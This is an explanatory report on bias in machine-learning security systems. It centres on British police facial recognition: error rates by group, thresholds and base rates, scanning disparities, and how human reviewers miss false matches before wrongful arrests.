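# Assessing the social impact of bias in machine-learning security and safety systems

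## What these systems decide, and what bias and social harm mean here

Machine-learning security and safety systems are programs that identify, screen, detect or block people, objects or activity to prevent crime, fraud, abuse or physical injury. The programs derive their rules from many examples, such as photographs of faces or records of past fraud, instead of having engineers write the rules by hand. Police forces use such systems to match faces in the street against lists of wanted people, welfare agencies to rank claims by suspicion of fraud, car makers to brake for pedestrians, and phone companies to block scams. All of these systems make mistakes, and the mistakes often affect some groups more than others. Assessing the social impact of that bias means finding out who is stopped, who loses a payment, who goes unprotected, and whether anyone puts it right.

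British police scanned 8.6 million faces with live cameras in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) reports that biometric systems at airports processed more than 9 million international travellers to the United States in the first half of 2021, so even a slight difference in performance between groups affects many people.

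### Five kinds of decision

The same technology can do quite different jobs, so it helps to sort systems by the decisions they inform. Each kind can produce false positives, where it flags a person or event it should not have flagged, and false negatives, where it misses one it should have caught.

| Decision | Example | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Police compare a face with a list of wanted people | Officers stop someone who is not on the list | A wanted person walks past |
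| Risk scoring | A welfare agency ranks claims by likelihood of fraud | Investigators open a case on an honest claimant | A fraudulent claim goes through |
| Detection | Sensors look for weapons, gunshots or pedestrians | Guards search a bag with an umbrella in it | A car does not brake for a person |
| Filtering | A platform blocks scams and abusive posts | A harmless post disappears | A scam reaches its victim |
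| Access check | A phone or website checks identity or age | The rightful owner cannot get in | An impostor gets in |

In the last row of the table, a refusal counts as the flag. Engineers who build face and fingerprint locks usually count a match as the "positive", so a false positive in their figures means the lock let a stranger in. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention applies.

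Identification also comes in several forms. Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event to compare a still image of an unknown person (the probe image) with a stored collection of known faces (the reference database). Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes another form in which an officer photographs someone on the spot and checks the picture through a phone app. British police forces ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, and by March 2026 live cameras were in use at 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales.

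Systems also differ in who acts on a flag. A car brakes by itself, while a face match goes to an officer. Google's malware filter for Android falls in between. It estimates the probability that each new app submitted to the Play store is abusive, and a high score can send the app to a human reviewer.

### Thresholds and base rates

Most of these systems produce a score and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold. Some British police systems disregard any live face match that scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises forces not to aim for the highest possible detection rate, because they may then get too many false alerts to manage.

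A small example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose 10,000 people pass a checkpoint and ten of them are real targets. The base rate, which is the proportion of people examined who have the property in question, is then one in a thousand. Suppose the system also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 people, or about 100. Even if it catches all ten targets, guards face about 110 flags, about 100 of them on innocent people.

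With a higher threshold, false positives might fall to 0.1% while the system catches only seven of the ten targets. Guards would then face 17 flags, seven of them correct, and three targets would get through. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does compared with a missed target, which can't be determined from any score. StatsChat's *Facial recognition* (2019), a statistics blog post about police trials, criticizes press coverage because hardly anyone asks what the error rate ought to be, which would require weighing the harm of false matches against the benefit of true ones.

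Accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. The original checkpoint system classified 99% of people correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would have classified 99.9% correctly. *Facial recognition* (2026), an essay on cameras in British shops, applies the same arithmetic to shoplifting, which it estimates occurs in about one shop visit in 10,000. Software that flagged nobody would therefore be 99.99% accurate. Even if software correctly classified 99.99% of thieves and 99.99% of honest customers, it would still accuse one innocent person for every thief it caught.

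The choice of denominator can mislead just as badly. The College of Policing divides false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera, and suggests that this rate should be 0.1% or less in most settings. In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in London produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. POST gives the rate as 0.0003%, far below the suggested maximum, but the same ten errors are about 0.5% of alerts. Both figures are correct. A passer-by can use the first to judge how likely a false alert is, while an officer needs the second to judge how far to trust an alert.

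Two London pilots in 2026 show how much depends on the base rate. In the south London borough of Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras, and the police reported one false alert|

 in the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The pilot led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). At London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June with one false alert and no correct ones, as Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) records. By late September the railway total had passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras, at a cost of £320,000, as Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail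 trial*, reports.

The false positive rates in Croydon and at the stations in June were almost identical, at about one in half a million. But at most one alert in 174 was wrong in Croydon, while every alert at the stations was wrong. This is probably because far fewer people on the watchlist walked through the stations, though the choice of watchlist and missed matches may also have contributed. The Croydon figure is also tentative, because the force had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch's *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared.

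### Three things people mean by "bias"

People who disagree about whether a system is biased are often talking about different things.

Engineers usually use "bias" to mean unequal error rates. At the same threshold, the system produces more false positives or false negatives for one group than for another, a difference known as an error-rate gap. If 5,000 people from each of two groups pass through a checkpoint once, and the false positive rate is 0.5% for group A and 1.5% for group B, the system wrongly flags about 25 people from A and 75 from B. If guards respond to every flag with the same quick look at a passport, the groups differ only in how often the system makes errors. Tests in 2025 of a face-matching algorithm common in British policing found more false positives for Black and Asian faces, according to POST.

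Campaigners often use "bias" to mean unequal exposure, where the system examines members of one group more often than members of another. Suppose the false positive rate is 1% for everybody, but police put the cameras where group B lives and scan 8,000 of its members for every 2,000 from group A, from populations of equal size. The system then wrongly flags 80 members of B for every 20 of A, even though a laboratory test of the software would find no difference between the groups. Something like this seems to happen with handheld scans. The London Assembly has published a Big Brother Watch finding that South Wales officers were almost four times as likely to scan non-white people as white people. Officers choose whom to scan, so that disparity arises before the software compares anything. When a system protects people, the harm falls instead on the group it doesn't reach.

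The same error can also have unequal consequences. Suppose a fraud system checks two claimants once each and wrongly suspends a month's benefit for both. The claimant with savings is annoyed, and the one without misses the rent. Police practice can also make one error more harmful than another. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) distinguishes a false alert, which an operator rejects on screen before anyone approaches the person, from a confirmed false alert, which comes to light only after officers have engaged them. A passer-by may never notice the first kind. By contrast, South West Londoner describes a man named Thompson whom officers held for 30 minutes and threatened with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

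Mixing up these meanings leads to bad inferences from real data. Eight of the ten false facial recognition alerts in London in 2024–25 involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. How surprising the imbalance is depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about one time in 18 if half the people scanned were Black, and about one time in 13,000 if one in five were. If the cameras stood mainly in Black neighbourhoods, that could explain the imbalance without a gap in error rates, and the concern would instead be Black people's greater exposure to scanning.

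The three disparities also multiply. If group B faces four times the exposure and three times the false positive rate, its members receive about twelve times as many wrongful flags on average. If each wrongful flag also does them twice as much harm, the total harm per person is about 24 times as great. Each disparity has its own remedy. Better training data may close an error-rate gap, but it doesn't change where cameras are placed or how long officers hold someone.

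### What counts as social harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five kinds. They define harm as the "adverse lived experiences" that follow from a system's use, so the definition focuses on the person affected rather than the software.

Allocative harms are lost opportunities and resources, as when a fraud screen wrongly denies someone welfare benefits. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people, who then put in extra effort or give up. Kleidermacher and colleagues describe how this can weaken security, because people whose phones keep failing to recognise their faces may switch the lock off.

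Interpersonal harms cover damaged relations between people, or between people and institutions, including loss of control over one's own life, loss of privacy and injury to health. Examples include constant scanning that leaves residents feeling watched, a stalker's misuse of a tracking app, and a collision caused by a car's failure to detect a pedestrian. Societal harms are effects on institutions and on inequality at large, and Shelby and colleagues list unreasonable searches and wrongful arrests among them.

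The remaining kind, representational harm, is easy to overlook because it can occur without anyone losing money or liberty. Filters for abusive content have been more likely to classify text as toxic when it mentions disability or LGBTQ identities. A user who sees an ordinary description of themselves blocked as abuse has been harmed, even if the post is restored an hour later.

These categories overlap, as Shelby and colleagues acknowledge. A wrongful arrest is a societal harm in their scheme, but the person arrested may also lose a job, an allocative harm, and sleep, an interpersonal harm. The scheme is useful as a checklist, but it does not rank harms by severity. It also draws on academic computing research, so it may miss harms that affected communities would put first.

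### Tests, audits and impact assessments

An accuracy test measures a system's performance against numerical targets set in advance. For live face cameras, police can put their own officers on a dummy watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how many the system catches. If the sample is large and varied enough, a test like this can reveal a gap in error rates between groups, but it can't show where a force will park its camera vans next year.

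The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes audits as external scrutiny that usually takes place once a system is in use. Audits include technical checks on inputs and outputs, reviews of whether a developer followed the rules, inspections by a regulator, and wider studies of effects on society. A "bias audit" is generally a technical check, so a system may pass one even if no one has examined exposure or consequences.

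An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may harm, how badly, and what will be done about it. Ideally, an organisation completes it before deployment and keeps it up to date. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, guidance from the UK's technology ministry, distinguishes this from an impact evaluation, which looks back at the effects once the system is running. For example, the British Transport Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), an equality impact assessment for the station cameras, notes under the heading of age that the reference images come from custody records and may be several years old, which a test on recent, well-lit photographs would not reveal.

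Research has so far focused on the parts that are easy to count. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of ethical performance from 257 papers. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output, and many measures had little connection to where people experience harm.

### From exposure to redress

Bias affects a person in five stages. The system examines someone (exposure) and produces a wrong result about them (error). An official or an automatic rule acts on the system's flag, or does nothing because the system raised none (official response). The person loses time, money, liberty, safety or access (consequence). They may or may not be able to learn of the error, contest it and have the harm put right (redress).

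Much of the variation lies in the official response, which software tests do not measure. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fairness in a model's outputs from fairness in the organisation that uses them, and from the cumulative effect on society. In its example of speech recognition in court, a transcription error is a flaw in the model, and it becomes an injustice when the faulty transcript enters the official record and a judge relies on it.

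Redress is the part that technical work most often leaves out. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists "contestability and redress" among five principles for regulating AI, and says that people should, where appropriate, be able to contest a harmful decision. To do that, they have to know about the decision. Someone whom an officer stops in the street at least knows that something happened, but a claimant whose payment is delayed because of a risk score may never learn that the score exists.

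## How an error-rate gap decides who is wrongly flagged

Police forces throughout the UK share the Police National Database, which includes a retrospective face search. Software from Cognitec compares the probe image, often a frame from a security camera or a phone, with about 19 million police custody photographs and returns the most similar faces, each with a score. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the interior ministry's account of a laboratory test of the software. The laboratory measured error rates for each group at several thresholds, and its results can be used to estimate how many people a given gap in error rates would wrongly pick out.

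### What the laboratory found

The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, ranging from custody-style portraits to selfies. The volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, and police cadets under 18. The reference database held about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White women and men. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

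In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914, the laboratory left the volunteer's photographs out, so any face the software returned was a mistake. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of this second group of searches that return a face above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches that had a correct answer. But an officer with a still from a shop camera doesn't know whether the person in it has ever been in custody. If they haven't, the software will return a list of lookalikes every time unless it has a threshold, which allows it to return nobody.

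| Threshold | True matches found, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, Asian men | FPIR, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 15.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. By age, it was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

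At a face-match threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed true matches more often for some groups than others. It found the true match for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects, including 83% of Black men. A miss matters less to the person in the picture, who may benefit from it, than to the victim of the crime or the family of a missing person whom police are trying to identify. At 0.85 the gaps in both false positives and missed matches were small. Black women had the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR), at 1.2%, and the software found 97% of true matches for both Black and White subjects. These results apply only to good photographs.

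The 9.9% rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. That range is wide for a test with thousands of searches, probably because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. A woman whose face resembles someone in the database in one photograph will often do so in the next, so the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of people than on the number of pictures.

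The difference between White subjects and the others at 0.8 is too large to put down to chance (p < 0.001). The ratio between Black and White women, reported in the news as almost 100 to 1, is much less certain. The rate for White subjects overall was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 points. A standard error as large as the rate would be expected if a single volunteer had produced all the false positives. One more falsely matched White volunteer could have halved the ratio.

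The ratio between two groups' error rates can also rise while both rates fall. At a threshold of 0.7, a search for a Black woman was about five times as likely to return a false candidate as one for a White woman, 72% against 15%. At 0.8 it was about a hundred times as likely, although false candidates were much rarer for both groups. The National Physical Laboratory notes that, in its results, a higher threshold increases the relative imbalance while reducing false positives for everyone. Anyone who judged the system by the ratio alone would choose the 0.7 threshold, which wrongly flags more people.

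### From a rate to a number of people

To turn a rate into a count, one also needs to know how often the software searches for members of each group:

**wrongful flags for a group = its searches without a true match × its FPIR**

Suppose police run 10,000 searches, at a threshold of 0.8, for people who are not in the database, and that these people have the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest. The arrest numbers in the laboratory's report give the following split across the six groups.

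| Group searched for | Searches | FPIR | Searches that return a false candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 68 | 3.0% | 2 |
| Asian men | 724 | 5.3% | 38 |
| Black women | 101 | 9.9% | 10 |
| Black men | 858 | 0.4% | 3 |
| White women | 1,331 | 0.1% | 1 |
| White men | 6,919 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | about 55 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

White people make up about 82% of the searches but account for only about one of the 55 errors. Asian men account for 7% of the searches and 70% of the errors. Black women have by far the highest error rate, but they account for only ten of the 55 errors because police arrest few of them. The error rate is what matters to an individual Black woman whom police search for, but a police force needs the counts to see which groups most of its errors will affect.

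The overall rate in this example is 0.55%, about a fifth of the 2.7% the laboratory measured. The software and threshold are the same, but the average fell because most of the searches are now for White men, for whom the software made no mistakes in the test. A force with a mostly White caseload could therefore publish a reassuring overall error rate without making the software any more accurate.

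The gap also affects how far an officer should trust a result, even though results for both groups look the same on the screen. If half of police searches for each group have a true match, then at 0.8 about one in 11 searches that return a candidate would be wrong for Black women, compared with about one in 1,000 for White women.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The total of 55 is rough. The standard error for Asian men is 2.2 points, which alone could shift the total by 16 searches either way, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to about 90. Rounding matters less. The 0.0% rate printed for White men could be just under 0.05% before rounding, which would add about three errors to the White total.

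A bigger problem is that the test photographs were high quality. The eyes were about 200 pixels apart and most volunteers faced the camera, whereas police often have to use dim or blurred images. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so a threshold that works well on its photographs may not work well on a police force's images.

The test's reference database also differs from the real one because it is balanced by group and about a hundred times smaller. If the 19 million custody photographs had the same mix as arrests, they would include roughly 190,000 of Black women and 13 million of White men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. Each extra face is another chance of a lookalike, so at the same threshold, false positives are probably more common in real use than in the test, and the increase is probably greatest for White men. That would narrow the gap, but it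 is unclear by how much.

The formula counts searches, but a search can return more than one wrong person, and the laboratory allowed up to 200 candidates per search. It also leaves out the trained operator and the investigating officer who are supposed to look at every candidate, because the laboratory tested only the software.

### Who ends up on the list

In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone already in the database whose custody photograph resembles the picture. It does no direct harm to the person in the picture, and may help them if they committed the crime, because police are looking at someone else. Being in custody once is enough to put a person at risk, perhaps even if it was not recent, since police inspectors found in 2026 that forces were holding custody images they should have deleted.

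The person the software returns usually belongs to the same group as the person searched for. If it makes a mistake in a search for a young Asian man, it will most likely return another young Asian man who has been in custody. So the demographic mix of the people searched for matters, and the laboratory says it can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

Its own figures for a threshold of 0.7 partly support this. With equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests, without changing the software, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%.

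Even after reweighting to the arrest mix, Black and Asian people make up about 18% of the searches but 56% of the false candidates. Some of that excess has little to do with the threshold, since their share of false candidates was already 37% when the laboratory set no threshold and every search returned somebody. That is probably partly because two thirds of the faces in the test database were Black or Asian. The unequal error rates at a threshold of 0.7 account for the rest of the excess.

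At 0.8 the remark looks even weaker. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 10,000 searches would produce about 310 errors instead of 55, and Black women instead of Asian men would account for most of them. The choice of whom to search for therefore changes the total and which minority group bears the largest share, but it makes almost no difference to the split between White people and everyone else. In both cases, about 98% or more of the errors occur in searches for Black and Asian people. The laboratory said only that the mix "can" have a larger effect, which is true but does little to defend the software.

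### The threshold that went up and came down again

Police chiefs learned of the gap in September 2024 from an earlier laboratory review. According to internal documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The proportion of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

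The police had a reasonable objection to the change. According to the council's documents, it greatly reduced the effects of bias by race, age and sex, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. In Home Office tests, a 2021 upgrade of the search software had increased correct matches sevenfold, and officers did not want to lose that gain. The Home Office says trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

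Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, responded by asking whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He added that wrong matches waste police time. DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design".

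Much of the disagreement depends on whether the possible matches lost in 42% of searches were correct. The two percentages count all possible matches, right or wrong. If most of the lost matches were false, the police gave up very little and the reversal is hard to defend. If most were true, the higher threshold left many offenders unidentified.

The laboratory's results give some support to the first reading. Even at 0.9 the software found 92% of true matches, so on pictures like the laboratory's, a stricter threshold could have removed three quarters of the results only if most of them were wrong. But real police pictures are worse, and a true match on a blurred frame gets a lower score, so the higher threshold probably removed many true matches too. The forces could settle this by rerunning a sample of solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many correct identifications are lost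 at the stricter one.

Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police now use. But the Home Office says the software finds more than 99% of true matches at that threshold, and in the laboratory's results it does so only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same test, the FPIR for Black women at the threshold police use is about 10% or higher on the laboratory's images.

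Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match, according to inspection figures cited on the blog of CaraComp, a face-comparison vendor (*Facial recognition technology*, 2026). The 74% may not cover the same searches as the earlier 56%, but a strict threshold would be unlikely to return matches so often.

The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the human checks work, because it depends on police forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes, and it leaves out people whom police questioned and then let go. At least one arrest after a false match has since been reported. In February 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face-matching software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

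The extra leads help victims of crime in every group, but the extra false matches fall mostly on Black and Asian people who have been in custody before. A police chief who weighs total leads against total errors will miss this, because it shows up only when the formula is applied to each group separately.

### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. Idemia's scores are on a different scale. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981, and the highest for a false one was 3,051. With any threshold between those two scores, the software made no mistakes, so there was no gap in error rates between groups.

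Gaps reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold out of that range, but they were smaller than the old software's. At a setting where 2% of searches without a true match returned somebody, the FPIR was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. At the old software's nearest equivalent setting, where the overall rate was 2.7%, the figures were 9.9% and 0.1%, respectively.

At a looser setting with an overall rate of 5%, the figures were 9.1% and 3.2%. The laboratory did not find the differences by ethnicity and sex statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women, so it could easily have missed a real gap of that size. At a very strict setting, the new software found 90% of true matches for Black women and 95% for Black men, a statistically significant difference.

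The new algorithm is clearly better, but whether it is fair in use will again depend on the threshold. Both of the earlier problems with the test apply here. Poor pictures will lower the scores of true matches, and a database of 19 million faces will raise the highest scores of false ones, so the two ranges may well overlap in practice. Forces would then have the same choice between more leads and fewer errors. The Home Office says in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test that it will monitor the system in use, and it leaves any change to the national settings to the police as a matter of operational policy, as was the case in 2024.

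The Home Office planned to test the new software operationally in early 2026 and expected it to be in use that year. In November 2026, however, police inspectors still reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that they had inspected the old software.

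Upgrading the existing software was also an option. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and Cognitec says its upgrades since then have significantly reduced bias. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but testing it would have been cheap compared with buying a new system.

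### Whom officers choose to scan

Equal error rates alone would not make the number of wrongful flags equal, because that number also depends on how many people in each group are scanned. The clearest British example is the phone scan, which officers check against custody photographs and other databases. A false match harms the person being scanned, who may face further questions or worse.

In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales Police scanned in this way, but only 7% of the area's residents and 11% of the people arrested there. *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Guardian's report of these figures, which Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request. The disparity was nearly fourfold relative to residents, as already mentioned, and about two-and-a-half-fold relative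 to arrests.

Both comparisons could mislead. Residents are a poor baseline if officers mostly scan people they already suspect. Arrests are closer to the situations in which officers use the phones, but they reflect earlier police decisions about whom to stop, so they may include the disparity being measured. The gap is large on either measure, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Officers scanned 271 people, of whom about 65 were from ethnic minorities. If the minority share of scans had matched the minority share of arrests, the number would have been about 30.

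The force said that the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality" and that it would keep its approach under review. It added that the number of scans was small and that each depended on the circumstances. Some scans did not imply wrongdoing, since about one in ten was for a suspected missing person and officers used the phones to identify a dead person about once a fortnight. But more than half involved people suspected of a crime, wanted by police or in breach of bail. The force could calculate the disparity among those scans from its own records, and that figure would be more informative than the overall 24%.

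The software probably isn't the cause of the fourfold disparity. South Wales uses a different algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, and *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary of an earlier laboratory test, reports no difference between groups when police used it for phone scans. A better algorithm would therefore reduce the number of people wrongly flagged but leave the disparity in place. The number of scans is also likely to grow. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a trial of phone scans with 100 officers, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

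### Errors per face or errors per alert

The formula divides errors by searches in which there was nothing to find. For live cameras, the number of false alerts per face scanned is a close equivalent, because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

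As with the London figures, the error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Nine errors among 1,380,882 faces is one in about 153,000, or 0.0007%. If each arrest followed from its own correct alert, there were at least 131 alerts, so at most 7% of alerts were wrong. That upper limit is about ten thousand times the rate per face, but the true share could be much lower, because some correct alerts probably didn't end in an arrest.

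The rate per face helps estimate how many passers-by a larger deployment would wrongly flag. Scanning ten million faces in similar conditions would produce about 65 false alerts. But the rate can't be compared with the 2.7% from the Police National Database test, because a live watchlist is far shorter than a national custody database and so is far less likely to contain a lookalike.

Neither rate shows whether the nine errors fell unevenly across groups. Checking that would require the police to publish the numbers of faces scanned and false alerts for each group. Even then, with only nine errors, all but the most extreme gap could be due to chance.

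## What happens to a person after a false alert

A false match in a retrospective search can put someone unconnected to the crime into a criminal investigation without their knowledge. Several people have a chance to catch the mistake before an arrest, but they often miss it, mainly because they rely, like the software, on how alike two faces look.

### From candidate list to dismissal

The process starts when an officer submits a probe image and the software returns a list of candidates, which may contain only lookalikes.

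A trained operator then compares the faces by eye. According to the British government's *police use of facial recognition factsheet*, an operator who confirms a match passes it to an investigating officer, who reviews it for accuracy and considers the other evidence. The investigator can then ask whether the person was in town that day, whether they are the right height, and whether anything besides their face connects them to the crime.

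A witness may also view a line-up. In England and Wales this is usually a set of video clips of the suspect and at least eight other people, while American detectives typically show six photographs. If the witness picks the suspect, the police appear to have a second piece of evidence.

An arrest requires reasonable grounds for suspicion in England and Wales and, in the United States, "probable cause", meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. The Metropolitan Police lists arrest as a possible result of a match in its data protection assessment of retrospective searches, and accepts that the searches would pose high risks to people without proper safeguards.

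How long a wrongly arrested person stays in custody depends mostly on things unrelated to the software. Police in England and Wales can normally hold a suspect for 24 hours without charge. In the United States, someone arrested on another state's warrant may spend weeks in a local jail before that state's officers collect them.

The arrest may still appear on background checks after prosecutors drop the charges. The new custody photograph may also stay in the reference database, where a later search can return it, so one false match can make another more likely.

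With live cameras, this process takes minutes. An officer sees the alert, stops the person and compares them with the watchlist picture. The person can object and show identity documents on the spot, which should settle the matter quickly, although it took Thompson 30 minutes in London.

### Why a second look at the face adds little

When the culprit isn't in the database, the software picks the best lookalike from millions of photographs. The operator and the witness then have a much harder time telling this person from the culprit than if police had found an innocent suspect in some other way, because that suspect would probably look quite different from the culprit.

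Suppose police run 100 searches with no threshold, and the culprit is in the database for only 50 of them. The software ranks the culprit first in those 50 and a lookalike first in the other 50. The operator confirms 45 of the culprits and 20 of the lookalikes. Witnesses then pick out 27 of the 45 culprits and 8 of the 20 lookalikes. Police now have a face match and a witness against 35 people, of whom 8, or 23%, are innocent.

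Now suppose the investigators check phone and bank records instead of holding a line-up. This clears 18 of the 20 lookalikes and none of the culprits, leaving 47 suspects, of whom two (4%) are innocent. The numbers are invented, but the difference has a real cause. A resemblance that fooled the software is likely to fool people too, whereas a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been near the crime.

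A line-up can still add evidence, because a witness who stood next to the culprit may remember their height or voice, which a photograph doesn't capture. But witnesses are usually asked about the face, and they have no way of knowing that a computer chose one of the faces because it resembled the culprit's.

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested it with 376 volunteers, who rated how similar pairs of faces were. The researchers showed one group labels that marked each pair as the same person or different people, and told them the labels came from a computer. They told a second group that the labels came from a human, and showed a third group no labels.

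The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human, even though volunteers said they trusted human judgement less. The labels did not change how well people could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The volunteers still looked carefully at the faces, but a "same person" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match.

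This suggests that telling operators to pay more attention won't solve the problem. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann that supports this. A fictitious algorithm labelled 60% of the pairs of faces correctly and 20% incorrectly, and left the rest unresolved. Participants did better on the correctly labelled pairs and worse on the incorrectly labelled ones, even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels. In the 2025 experiment, people relied on the software more when they were short of time.

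In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people's ratings more than twice as much when the faces were masked as when they were unmasked. A blurred frame from a shop camera probably has a similar effect, since it also gives the viewer less to go on. Telling participants how often the algorithm made mistakes removed the extra influence caused by the masks. Police could do the same at little cost.

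Most of these studies used a balanced mix of matching and non-matching pairs, but mismatches can be rare in practice. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* used mismatches for only 10% of its pairs and showed participants the real output of a very accurate system. Compared with people who saw a similarity score, people who saw only a verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. No participant did as well as the software, which made no mistakes on these faces.

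*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews research in which help from face-matching software raised people's accuracy on average. But an innocent person who has already been flagged depends on reviewers noticing the software's mistake. Better reviewers are therefore needed even when the software is more accurate than they are.

The experiment closest to police work is an older one, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). Participants searched lists of candidates that software had picked from a large database of passport photographs, rather than judging single pairs. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

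The last result is the most useful for policy. It suggests that experience alone doesn't make a good reviewer, but selection and intensive training may. A police force that says a "trained operator" checks every match should therefore say what kind of training its operators receive, and ideally publish how often they reject a false candidate in a blind test.

None of these experiments involved real suspects. A volunteer has less reason to be careful than an officer whose mistake could jail someone, but also less reason to hope the match is right. The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists, but weak evidence about how often it leads to a wrongful arrest.

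### What British inspectors found

British police defend retrospective searches mainly by saying that people check every match. After the National Physical Laboratory reported on the old software's bias, forces reissued training and guidance reminding users of the manual safeguards. South Wales Police said that its use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in its area and that it had seen no false alerts for several years, Computer Weekly reported.

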